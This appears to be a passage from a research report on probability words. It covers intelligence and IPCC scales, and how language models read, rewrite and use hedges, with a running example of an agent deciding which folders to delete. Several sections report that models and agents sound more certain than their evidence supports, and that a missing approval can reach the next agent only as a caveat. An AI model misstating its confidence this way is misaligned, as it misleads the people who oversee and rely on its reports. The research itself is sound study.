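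The IPCC similarly separates confidence from probability. Mastrandrea and colleagues define five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", based on the evidence and how far experts agree. They tell IPCC authors that they should normally give a likelihood only when confidence is high or very high, and that they should not use "about as likely as not" to express ignorance. A forecast of a 50% chance of rain can be well supported, but a model may output "50%" only because it lacks the information to make an estimate.

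People have found it difficult to distinguish likelihood from confidence. A 2019 paper from the US National Intelligence University reports that confusion continued after the 2015 directive, and calls the two judgments distinct but related. Its example is analysts who say that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow, but that they have low confidence in this judgment. The combination makes no sense, because weak evidence should have kept them from saying "almost certainly". Climate scientists have had similar trouble. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes criticism that IPCC authors applied the framework inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remain unclear.

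### Do people follow the scales?

Publishing a definition does little to change how people read a word. Ho and colleagues reanalysed answers from British and Australian participants who had read eight sentences from an IPCC report, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Although participants could look at the IPCC's table while they read, only 27% of the British and 25% of the Australian best estimates fell inside the official ranges. Readers mostly took the extreme phrases to be less extreme than the IPCC intended.

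The answers came from a large international study led by David Budescu, which also tested sentences with the numerical range printed beside the word. Readers' interpretations were closer to the official meanings with this format than with a separate table, probably because readers can't easily avoid a number in the sentence but have to stop reading to look up a table.

Another approach is to change the scale to fit its readers. Ho and colleagues built new ranges from the membership functions of about 340 Americans. "Likely" became 40–75% and "very likely" 75–100%. When they tested these ranges abroad, 50% of British estimates and 45% of Australian estimates fell inside them. That is a clear improvement, but at least half the estimates still fell outside. Part of the gain also comes from wider ranges, since "very likely" now covers 25 points instead of 10. Wider ranges capture more estimates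 but make the words less informative. The new range for "likely" also starts at 40%, so a writer could use the word for something that probably won't happen.

The method worked better with professionals. Ho and colleagues derived a scale from the judgments of 34 Canadian intelligence analysts and tested it on 27 British ones. On average, 79% of the British analysts' judgments fit the new scale, compared with 53% for the official American scale and 56% for the British scale then in use. For most phrases, though, their judgments fit the American scale better than the British one. The new scale's advantage over the American one may be somewhat exaggerated, because the analysts rated only multiples of 10%, and the American range for "almost certainly", 95–99%, doesn't contain one.

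Those analysts were rating phrases that the researchers had chosen. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, let 26 British analysts choose their own. She showed them 11 spinners, whose black area ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and asked them to describe in words the chance of landing on black. They produced 160 phrases. Half the analysts used "likely", for chances from 60% to 80%, which fits the American range. But they used "unlikely" for chances from 10% to 40% and "possible" for chances from 10% to 60%. Nobody used "realistic possibility", which then covered a quarter of the official British scale, or "roughly even chance", one of the American terms for the middle.

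Dhami did not ask the analysts to follow an official scale, so her results describe their habits rather than how well they can follow one. Still, analysts have to set those habits aside to follow a scale whenever they write a report, and a contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, doubts that they usually do. The contributor calls the American scale restrictive and cumbersome, and says that analysts seldom consult it, especially when they share a judgment by email or phone.

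### What happened when researchers kept score

All of these tests measure whether writers and readers mean the same thing by a word, not whether the forecasts are accurate. Most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021).

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from one intelligence unit, covering March 2005 to December 2011. The analysts had written a number beside each probability word, as in "very unlikely [1/10]", and subject experts determined what had happened. In 94% of the forecasts, the analysts were on the correct side of 50%. The AUROC was 0.94. The Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.24 for someone who always gave the overall frequency of the events as the probability.

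The analysts erred mainly by being too cautious. Events they judged probable happened more often than they said, and events they judged improbable happened less often. They were more cautious on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. A reader who acts only when the stated probability is above some threshold would therefore hold back too often.

Mandel and Barnes corrected for the caution with a formula that pushes each probability *f* towards the nearer end of the scale:

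*t* = *f*^*a* / (*f*^*a* + (1 − *f*)^*a*)

With *a* = 2.2, the value that worked best, a 75% forecast becomes about 92%. The typical gap between forecast probability and observed frequency fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. The value of *a* was chosen using the same forecasts that were used to measure the improvement, so new forecasts might improve less.

These figures leave out two groups of forecasts. About 20% of the numerical forecasts were too loosely worded for the experts to say clearly whether they had come true. And about 16% of all forecasts had no number, because the analysts had used words like "could" or "might". When Mandel and Barnes gave each of these a probability of 50%, the Brier score rose to 0.097, which is still good. The problem was larger in their next study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), where they extracted 3,622 forecasts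 but could code only 2,013. They translated those from words into numbers and found them again well calibrated but too cautious.

The 2014 study had no comparison group of analysts working without numbers, so it can't show that the scale produced this accuracy. Senior analysts separated events from non-events better than junior ones did, which suggests that skill mattered. The numbers did let someone outside the unit detect both the analysts' skill and their excessive caution, and then correct for the caution.

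### The cost of rounding

Even if everyone follows a scale perfectly, putting a forecast into a band throws information away. The loss is easy to calculate for the Brier score. If an event has probability *p* and the forecaster reports *m*, the expected score is:

*p*(1 − *m*)² + (1 − *p*)*m*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*m* − *p*)²

Rounding therefore adds (*m* − *p*)². If a reader replaces each American band with its midpoint, and the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1% and 99%, rounding adds about 0.003 on average. That is small compared with the analysts' score of 0.074, though it would be a larger share of the score for a forecaster who is rarely wrong. Mandel and Barnes found a similarly small effect on calibration. When they rounded their corrected forecasts to the values on the unit's own scale, the typical gap rose only from 4.2 to 4.6 points.

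But an average score can hide the errors that matter most to an agent. That rounding turned 90% into 100%, which worsens the average only slightly, but an agent that is 100% sure will risk any loss, however large.

Rounding can also push an estimate across a decision threshold. Suppose correctly deleting a folder gains $10 and a mistake costs $240, so deleting is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 96%. An agent that reads "almost certain" as 97%, the middle of the American range, will delete the folder. If the writer's estimate was 95%, deleting loses $2.50 on average. Reading the phrase as 95%, the bottom of its range, prevents this, but the agent then also leaves the folder alone when the estimate was 99% and deleting would have gained $7.50 on average.

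The highest term on a scale limits how much a program can justify risking. If the program treats each word as the bottom of its range, "almost certain" means 95% in both the American and British systems, which justifies risking at most 19 times the possible gain. The IPCC's "virtually certain" starts at 99%, which justifies risking at most 99 times the gain. No word on any of these scales reaches the threshold of about 99.9% from the earlier example, in which files worth $10,000 were at stake.

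### False precision

The UK government says it uses words to avoid false precision, since most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data. Several analysts in the DIA's trial also warned that a percentage could make a hunch look more precise than it was. Dhami cites research by Alan Barnes in which Canadian analysts shared this worry and also feared that, because numbers are easy to check, managers might use them to judge an analyst's performance.

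In a 2011 report that Marchio quotes, the US National Research Council warned that without numbers, analysts can neither communicate their conclusions clearly nor evaluate their accuracy over time.

Official guidance also allows intervals. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a range such as 90–95% to a word when there is enough information to give one. Ho and colleagues suggest using both, so a writer can say "very likely" and add a narrower range when the evidence allows it. They concede that numbers can be ambiguous too, since some readers take "70%" to mean "at least 70%" and others "about 70%". This disagreement is much smaller than the one on Kent's board.

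The British position is also a little odd, because a scale that defines "likely" as roughly 55–75% is already numerical. The analyst's estimate is still vague, but the vagueness is now a 20-point range. Using the word in place of that range only makes the range easier for readers to forget.

The scored forecasts are the best reply to the critics. If the analysts' numbers had been just hunches presented as numbers, they would not have distinguished what happened from what didn't nearly so well. The remaining errors were mostly underconfidence, the opposite of what the critics feared. But this evidence comes from one unit of trained analysts, and it doesn't show that any other writer's numbers deserve the same trust.

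### What a program can enforce

Software could easily solve many of the problems that defeated Kent. A program can reject any report that contains "serious possibility" and ask for a term from the list. It can print the range beside the word every time, record which version of the scale applied, and require separate fields for likelihood and for the quality of the evidence. It can apply these rules consistently, regardless of writers' habits or a director's request for an exception.

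If the writer is also a program, the probability word may be unnecessary. Kent's second chart worked better than his first because he started with the numbers and then found words for them. An agent that starts with a number and passes it to another program gains nothing by converting it into "likely" and back, and it loses precision. The scale is useful when a person will read the report, or when the model has produced only words.

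In that last case, enforcing the scale sets what a word is supposed to mean, but it can't make the writer use the word correctly. Suppose a model follows ICD 203's wording exactly and calls 200 folders "almost certainly unused", but only 170 of them are. The program reads the phrase as a probability of at least 95%, which meets its threshold of 0.95, so it deletes all 200. Each correct deletion gains $10 and each mistake costs $190, so the program loses $4,000 even though it applied the scale correctly.

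## Do people and models read each other's hedges correctly?

An official scale defines what a hedging word should mean, but most agents don't use one. When an agent writes "the files are probably unused," the server's owner, or a second agent that will run the deletion, has to work out how sure the writer was. They read the hedge correctly if they infer the probability the writer had in mind. The writer may still be wrong, and whether hedged answers are wrong more often is a separate question.

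### How models read probability words

Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, including small open-weight ones such as Mistral 7B and large ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". Each model did this ten times, and the researchers compared the averages with human averages compiled by Mosteller and Youtz. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave almost the same values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which models put at about 51 and people at about 37. People disagree about what this word means, so neither average reliably shows what a given person means by it.

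For most other words, positive and negative, models gave somewhat higher numbers than people did. Petridis and colleagues conclude that people will underestimate the probabilities that models' words express. For example, an agent's report that a fault is "unlikely" may stand for a higher probability than its reader assumes. This conclusion assumes that models use a word for the same probability when writing as they assign to it when reading, which the test did not check.

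The upward bias looked larger for negative words, but the evidence is weak, and the researchers call it only suggestive. The extra bias averaged about 2 points (p = 0.05), with a median of only 0.9 points, and it was no longer significant when the models also had to explain their answers.

Models' numbers for opposite words were more consistent than people's, whose numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to well under 100. The table shows the sums that Petridis and colleagues found.

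| Pair | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible + certain | 98 | 99.9 |
| Very unlikely + very likely | 93 | 95.7 |
| Improbable + probable | 84 | 91.3 |
| Unlikely + likely | 85 | 95.7 |

An agent will therefore usually assign more similar probabilities to "unlikely to be in use" and "likely to be unused" than a person would. Individual models varied, though, and a gap of 4 points can change what the agent does when the probability is near an action threshold.

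Another test checked whether each model was consistent when it turned numbers into words and back. The researchers gave a model a number, such as 83, and asked for a matching word or short phrase. In a separate query, they asked the same model what number that phrase stood for. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average, because the starting numbers were spread evenly from 0 to 100. GPT-5.5 did best, with an average error of 4.5 points, followed by other large models such as Claude Opus 4.5 at 6.6. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was off by 15. GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen 14B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B all did worse than they would have by always answering 50.

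Some of this error is unavoidable. If a model answers with only *k* different numbers, its average error can't fall below about 25/*k* points. GPT-5.5 used 15 different numbers, which gives a minimum of 1.7, so most of its error came from inconsistency. Even an error of 4.5 points is large at the top of the scale, because if 95% comes back as 90.5%, the implied chance of a mistake nearly doubles, from 5% to 9.5%.

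A model can have a small error on this test and still misread words. If it called 20% "likely" and then read "likely" as 20%, it would get a perfect score. Two models can also each be self-consistent but disagree with each other, which matters when one agent writes a report and another reads it.

Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent, but it increased the disagreement between models. It also caused some bizarre failures. In one trial, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b put "almost certain" at 1% because it had estimated how often the exact text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing. A program could catch an error that large by comparing the model's answer with a table that lists a probability for each hedging word.

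Older models matched people less closely. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared models with 123 people surveyed on 17 expressions. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 of them and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 points for "likely" and by 10 points for "probable" and "unlikely", but matched it for "almost certain" and "highly likely". The two studies used different prompts and groups of people, so they don't show how much newer models have improved.

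Tang and colleagues also asked the questions in Chinese. Most answers changed little, but the median for "we doubt" moved by 40 points in GPT-4 and 65 in GPT-3.5. The translation may explain this, since a common Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect", which suggests that a claim is true. An agent that translates a report before reading it could mistake doubt about a claim for belief in it.

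### When the reader already has an opinion

All of these tests presented the words alone or in neutral sentences. In a real report, a hedge qualifies a claim that the reader may already believe or doubt. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to test whether such prior beliefs change how models read the hedge.

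Ten models were first given sentences that offered no way to judge the claim, such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets", and asked how likely Maria thinks it is. Seven of them matched a randomly chosen person's answers more often than another person did.

The researchers then used trivia statements, some true and some false. The question was still what the speaker believed, so whether the statement was true should not have mattered. But the six best models gave numbers that were 7 points lower on average when the statement was false. For "possible", the gap was about 50 points. In another test, with 400 school science statements, nine of the ten models had a significant gap of 6 to 17 points. The effect was much smaller in people.

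ChatGPT wrote headlines for two passages with the same structure, each describing scientists who thought a claim "probable". Its headlines said that scientists "conclude" that human activity is the main driver of climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" between early vaccination and a higher risk of autism. The headlines no longer show that both groups of scientists expressed the same degree of confidence, though a reader may be glad that ChatGPT played down the false claim about vaccines.

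This distortion can make an agent count its own opinion twice. Suppose one agent checks access records and reports that a folder is "probably unused", meaning 75%. A second agent has independent evidence from the configuration files, which on its own would give 80%. If the folder had an even chance of being unused before either agent looked, the two sources can be combined by multiplying their odds:

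(0.75 / 0.25) × (0.80 / 0.20) = 12

Odds of 12 to 1 are a probability of about 92%. If the second agent's own opinion leads it to read "probably" as 83%, the odds become about 19.5 to 1, or just over 95%. With $10 to gain and $190 to lose, the threshold for deleting the folder is 95%, so the agent deletes it, even though at the correct probability each such deletion loses about $5 on average.

The models in that study are old, and there seems to be no published repeat of the test on current ones. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It had newer models rewrite scientific findings and separately asked them whether they agreed with each finding. If belief distorted the rewriting, models should have strengthened the claims they agreed with and weakened the others. The paper found no meaningful correlation between a model's agreement with a claim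 and how its rewriting changed the claim's strength.

This is some reason to doubt that the 2024 result applies to current models, but rewriting a sentence is a different task from estimating what a speaker believes. A model may also be much less confident about a specialised research finding than about the capital of Peru. An agent with direct evidence about a folder could be closer to the Peru case.

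### Hedges that change on the way

Agents often work from summaries that another model wrote, and a summary may drop a hedge before the agent can read it. *From 'May' to 'Is'* is mainly about how such rewriting affects expressions of certainty. In one example, a radiology report said that lung disease might explain a finding, and the model's paraphrase said that it did.

To measure these changes at scale, Belem, Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini compare each original with its rewrite and judge which sounded more certain. They checked its judgments against those of 129 people, who often disagreed with one another. The model agreed with their average better than a typical person did. The test counts any noticeable change, even a slight one.

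Five models paraphrased single sentences from scientific papers, and between 38% and 64% of the paraphrases differed in certainty from the original. For radiology sentences, the range was 24% to 38%. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, although Llama 3.3 70B lowered it more often in the radiology tasks.

Cautious sentences, whose hedges an agent most needs, changed the most. Four of the five models made 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific sentences more certain. Models did the same to 25% to 30% of the least certain radiology sentences.

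Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, 20% sounded more certain than the originals after one round, and 40% did after five. With scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first round. A report that passes from a searching agent to a planning agent and then to an agent that runs commands could go through several such rounds.

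Larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of scientific findings when rewriting them as news, compared with 75% for Haiku. On radiology paraphrases, the two were almost equal, at 27% and 29%. Telling models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the level of certainty helped a little, reducing the share of scientific paraphrases that changed the certainty from 51% to 40%. Increases and decreases in certainty also became about equally common, which removes the bias on average but doesn't help an agent that has to act on a single sentence.

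Agents more often summarise whole documents than single sentences. When the models summarised or rewrote academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims that could be matched to the original. They raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. For full radiology findings, they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of such claims. The researchers treat these figures as initial evidence because they have not validated the document-level judge against people in the same way.

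Summaries can also broaden a claim without changing its hedge, for example by turning "most of the files in this folder are unused" into "the files in this folder are unused". *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo's summaries were about 2.6 times as likely as the original abstracts to contain a broad generalisation. For two newer models, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, the summaries were 9 and 39 times as likely. Claude models made such generalisations least often.

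Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, has no obvious setting that fixes both problems. In the generalisation study, summaries written at temperature 0 were 76% less likely to contain a broad conclusion than those written at 0.7. But Belem, Wu and colleagues found that rewriting at temperature 0 changed certainty more often than at temperature 1, mostly by increasing it.

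Summaries may also drop some kinds of hedge more than others. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese YouTube videos lost more conversational hedges than they gained formal ones. If this holds for agents, summarizing a report is more likely to remove an informal "I think" than a formal "it is possible that".

Even a perfect summary can't preserve doubt that the writer never expressed. Suppose one agent is unsure which of two folders to delete and another is certain. If they choose the same folder, they issue the same delete command, and the next program can't tell which agent was unsure. Shi, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) that this makes fragile decisions look reliable, because a complete and valid command looks like one that somebody has checked.

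In experiments by Shi and colleagues, passing along a signal of uncertainty reduced overconfidence in every receiving model tested. They would prefer to pass along some of the sending model's internal activations, because a single score can't show whether the doubt comes from weak evidence, an ambiguous request or a poor choice of tool. In a small test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, activations revealed its uncertainty better than a score or a written description did. But this method needs access to the sending model's internals and a receiving model that can use them. The researchers accept that scores and written explanations remain useful for simpler risks.

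Firm instructions can also weaken in a handoff. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a missing approval that should have stopped an action often reached the next agent only as a caveat.

### How people read a model's hedges

The language of a report can affect how sure the agent seems to the server's owner. In the seven-language study by Terranova and colleagues, GPT-5 mini wrote hedged answers at four intended levels of confidence. Native speakers' lower and upper bounds for an answer's confidence were on average 23 points apart in English and 29 in Hindi. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher numbers than most other groups to answers meant to show the lowest confidence, and Japanese speakers gave lower numbers to answers meant to show high confidence.

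Only seven to ten people per language remained after the researchers removed unreliable participants. Native speakers had not checked the phrases in every language beforehand, so some of the differences may come from GPT-5 mini's writing rather than the readers.

Software can predict these readings fairly well. Terranova and colleagues built a program that finds the most similar hedges in their data and averages the human readings of them. It came within 7.5 percentage points of the average human reading, compared with 18 for a version of Llama 3.1 8B they trained for the task. Before sending a sentence, an agent could use such a program to check how its owner will probably understand it. This would not reveal how sure the agent was, because the program predicts only the reader's interpretation.

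People also systematically overestimate how accurate models' answers are, according to Petridis and colleagues' summary of *What large language models know and what people think they know*, a 2025 study by Mark Steyvers and colleagues. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer whether or not it was more accurate. So an owner might trust "probably unused" more when it follows three paragraphs about access records, even if those paragraphs add no evidence.

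Hedges make people more cautious, but this is useful only if people doubt the answers that are likely to be wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" reduced people's confidence and made them accept fewer answers, without improving accuracy.

Poelitz and colleagues tested whether better-placed hedges would help. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI (GPT-4.1) picks one from 24 similar pieces, but the person can't see which one it picked. The 210 participants read the conversations from that person's position. They judged how likely the AI was to have picked the right piece and how confident it sounded, and said whether they would accept the move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer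 instruction. The AI was right only about 36% of the time.

Each participant saw one of five versions:

| Version | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges placed by an oracle | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges from the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
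| Original message, with a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original message, participants could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped considerably, even without a hedge, because people could compare the piece described with the one they had asked for. An agent can be similarly precise by giving a folder's full path and the date it was last opened, instead of writing "I'll delete the old files".

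The researchers acted as the oracle. They knew which moves were wrong, and they added hedges to about half of those and to none of the right ones. With these hedges, participants judged moves about as well as those who could see the board. Participants treated a hedge as a real but limited warning. For hedged wrong moves, they rated the AI as sounding 50 points less confident but only 17 points less likely to be right.

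No working agent has an oracle, so the researchers also placed hedges using GPT-4.1's own uncertainty. They had the model divide its belief among the available pieces and added a hedge when that belief was spread widely enough. This put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. So 69% of the hedges fell on errors, barely better than chance, since about 64% of all moves were wrong.

False alarms, meaning hedges on right moves, cut acceptance of those moves from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of hedged wrong moves fell less, from 57% to 41%, and that drop was not statistically significant. Acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. The rise may be chance, or people may have taken the absence of a hedge as reassurance.

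Poelitz and colleagues conclude that badly placed hedges can do more harm than good. Their evidence of harm is weaker than this suggests, because participants who saw these hedges did not differ significantly in how often they accepted moves from those who saw only the description. The researchers also did not formally test the false alarms alone. There is stronger evidence that the oracle's hedges worked better than the model's own. Participants said what they would do about recorded moves, and they might behave differently in a live task.

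Because of the false alarms, the hedges help overall only if accepting a wrong move does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as accepting a right move does good. Out of 100 moves, 36 would be right and 64 wrong. Based on the averages in the table, people who saw only the description would accept about 28 right moves and 37 wrong ones. With the model's own hedges, they would accept about 22 right moves and 32 wrong ones. Before rounding, that is 6.7 fewer right moves and 4.4 fewer wrong ones.

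Deleting the folder, with $190 to lose and $10 to gain, is well past that point, so even these hedges would be better than none. (An owner who knew the agent was right only 36% of the time should refuse every deletion at those stakes.) A false alarm also does less harm when the reader can ask a question. If the owner replies "which files?" and the agent's answer resolves the doubt, the false alarm only delays a good deletion.

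## When a model hedges, is it more often wrong?

In the puzzle game, Poelitz and colleagues added the hedges themselves. Models usually choose their own hedges. The server's owner needs to know whether a folder the agent calls "probably unused" is more likely to be in use than one it calls "unused". The answer depends partly on what "probably" is supposed to mean.

A hedging word could have its ordinary human meaning. If people read "probably" as about 70%, then about 70% of the claims a model marks "probably" should be true. A person reading the agent's report needs the word to have this meaning, but a program can use the agent's record instead. Suppose 97% of an agent's "probably" claims and 60% of its "I think" claims turn out to be true. A person would underestimate the "probably" claims, while a program with the agent's record could treat each one as 97% likely to be true and act on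 it if its threshold is 95%. A program can use hedges this way if different words go with different accuracies and each word's accuracy stays the same from one task to the next.

Researchers also differ in what they compare hedges with. Some check whether the model's answers are correct. Others check how consistent the answers are, by asking the same question many times and counting how many match. Measuring consistency doesn't require an answer key, but a model can be consistently wrong. For example, an agent might misread a configuration file the same way all 20 times it is asked.

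### Hedges in ordinary answers

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared models' hedges with whether their answers were correct, interpreting the hedges as people do. They trained a small language model on people's ratings of hedged sentences to give any answer a confidence score. On new sentences, its scores were typically about 7 points from the average human rating. This slightly understates the error, because the researchers first discarded about three-quarters of the 50,000 ratings that were too far from those of their most careful raters.

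They then asked ten models short but difficult factual questions from SimpleQA. The table gives the AUROC of the hedges for six of the models, first with a plain question and then with an instruction to hedge when unsure.

| Model | Plain question | Told to hedge when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 |
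| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 |

When asked plain questions, seven of the ten models scored between 0.47 and 0.55, close to guessing. GPT-5 mini did much better, but its score fell to 0.54 and 0.57 on two other sets of questions. The researchers counted a refusal to answer as zero confidence, so some of the separation between right and wrong answers may come from refusals rather than hedges. All ten models improved when told to hedge, though GPT-5 barely did.

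Despite its poor result, GPT-5 had some information about its own errors. When Tao and colleagues asked it for a percentage instead, its AUROC was 0.72. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the opposite pattern, with an AUROC of 0.49 for its percentages and 0.82 for its hedges when told to use them. So neither format is reliably better across models.

These scores are easier to interpret for a model that only ever uses one hedge. If it hedges a share *w* of its wrong answers and a share *r* of its right ones, then:

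AUROC = 0.5 + (*w* − *r*) / 2

An AUROC of 0.62 would mean that the model hedges wrong answers 24 percentage points more often than right ones. Suppose an agent calls 1,000 folders unused and is right about 800 of them. It hedges 10% of its right claims and 34% of its wrong ones:

| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 80 | 68 | 46% |
| Not hedged | 720 | 132 | 15% |

This agent is wrong three times as often when it hedges as when it doesn't, so a hedge is a serious warning. But 132 of its 200 errors carry no hedge, and its unhedged claims are right only about 85% of the time. Both hedged and unhedged claims fall short of the 0.95 threshold for deletion, so the owner should not let the agent act on either without another check.

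### Do the words match the model's own uncertainty?

A model can't flag an error it has no sign of, so a fairer test might be whether it hedges when its answers to the same question vary. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on 16 models and ten datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and other subjects.

They split each response into separate claims. A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored how decisive each claim sounded, from 0 to 1. Its scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.67, which is decent but leaves plenty of disagreement. To estimate the model's confidence in a claim, the researchers generated 20 more responses to the same question and measured what fraction supported it. The faithfulness of a response is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence across its claims. For example, if a response makes one claim that sounds completely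 certain, and only 12 of the 20 other responses support it, its faithfulness is 0.6.

The researchers averaged these scores so that every level of confidence counted equally. A model that never hedges would therefore score 0.5, because its faithfulness equals its confidence at each level and the levels average 0.5. Without any instruction to express uncertainty, the models scored roughly that, with averages from 0.36 to 0.54. Many answers sounded almost completely decisive even when the model's other responses contradicted them.

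Adding a simple request to express uncertainty raised the averages only to between 0.50 and 0.62, even though the researchers used the best of several wordings for each model and dataset. More elaborate prompts, which are a way of correcting hedges, can do better.

However, a model can score well without showing its reader which claims to doubt. By the same arithmetic, a model that hedged every claim as an even chance would score 0.75, better than any of these averages. A better test is whether decisiveness rises with confidence. Liu, Yona and colleagues compared average decisiveness with average confidence across datasets and prompts, and found no statistically significant correlation for 14 of the 16 models. Individual answers within a dataset could still show a relationship, but for those 14 models, average decisiveness was a poor guide to how confident the model was on a given dataset.

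### Does a private meaning hold still?

Both studies interpret hedges as a person would, so a model that used "perhaps" for its surest answers would score badly even if it did so consistently. Two other studies let each model define its own hedging words.

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, defined the meaning of a confidence phrase as the model's accuracy when it uses that phrase. If GPT-4o used "fairly certain" in 200 answers and 150 were right, the phrase would mean 75%. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 32B, on seven datasets, including school mathematics, medical exams and legal cases.

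*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) compared hedging words with the model's self-agreement instead of its accuracy. For each word, Liu and Cohan averaged the model's agreement with itself over the sentences that contained the word. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets, and told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain.

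Six of the seven measures in each study have close counterparts in the other. The table shows the lowest and highest values among the models.

| Measure | Liu, Zong and colleagues: accuracy | Liu and Cohan: self-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Error when a word's meaning comes from the same dataset | 0.05–0.11 | 0.08–0.16 |
| Error when it comes from a different dataset | 0.10–0.25 | 0.12–0.29 |
| How much one word varies across datasets | 0.16–0.31 | 0.11–0.40 |
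| How much words differ within a dataset | 0.14–0.24 | 0.08–0.29 |
| Agreement between datasets on the ranking of words | 0.11–0.37 | 0.32–0.90 |
| Correlation between a word's meaning and accuracy on the dataset | 0.61–0.88 | 0.07–0.70 |

The errors in the first two rows are not quite comparable, because one study used ECE and the other used average absolute error. The third and fourth rows give the standard deviation divided by the mean. In the last two rows, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Liu, Zong and colleagues' remaining measure was the ECE of the models' stated percentages. Liu and Cohan instead checked whether words meant more confidence on datasets where a model scored better on faithfulness, and the relationship ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative.

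The meanings a model gives its hedging words are fairly stable within one dataset. A word table built from a model's answers to one set of medical questions works reasonably well on more questions from the same set. When a table is used on a different dataset, the average error in the accuracy study rises from 0.08 to 0.18. Asking the models for a percentage gave an error of 0.17, so a table built from another kind of task was no improvement.

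A hedging word's accuracy varies enough across datasets to change decisions. In the accuracy study, the standard deviation across datasets averaged 23% of a word's mean accuracy, or about 16 points for a word that is right 70% of the time overall. An agent whose "very likely" was right 96% of the time on old log files could easily be right only 80% of the time when it uses the phrase on financial records.

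Liu, Zong and colleagues found larger errors even within a single dataset when its questions came from many subjects. An agent's ordinary work looks more like these mixed datasets, since a server contains logs, invoices, backups and half-finished projects.

### Why the meaning moves

One cause is that some tasks are harder. Suppose a model says "probably" in 30% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones on every task. If it gets 90% of a task right, its "probably" answers are right about 82% of the time. If it gets only half of a task right, they are right 33% of the time. The high correlations in the last row of the table fit this explanation, since answers with a given word were right more often on datasets where the model was more accurate overall.

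This kind of movement would be manageable, because a program given the agent's accuracy on a task could work out what "probably" meant there. The ranking of the words would also stay the same, since a change in difficulty moves them all in the same direction.

But in the accuracy study, the ranking mostly did not hold across datasets. The average correlation between datasets was 0.21, so a phrase that marked a model's best answers on one dataset might mark mediocre ones on another. Small samples don't seem to explain this, because the average was the same whether the study included words that appeared at least ten times or only those that appeared at least 100 times. Besides the difficulty of the questions, the way models use these words seems to change between tasks.

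Liu and Cohan did find that 11 of their 13 models ranked words consistently, with correlations of 0.68 or more, but they counted the absence of a hedge as one of the words. When they removed it, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B, though one small model, Qwen3 1.7B, was unaffected. The two models whose correlations fell were therefore consistent mainly in the difference between hedging and not hedging. A program should put much less trust in the difference between "likely" and "I believe".

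Small samples matter more for the fourth row, which shows how much words differ from each other. If answers containing a word are right 70% of the time, a sample of ten will often show 60% or 80%. When Liu, Zong and colleagues raised the minimum number of appearances per word from ten to 100, the average difference between words fell from 0.20 to 0.12. Rare words may really be more extreme, but some of the apparent difference was probably chance. The variation of single words across datasets barely changed, so chance does not explain it.

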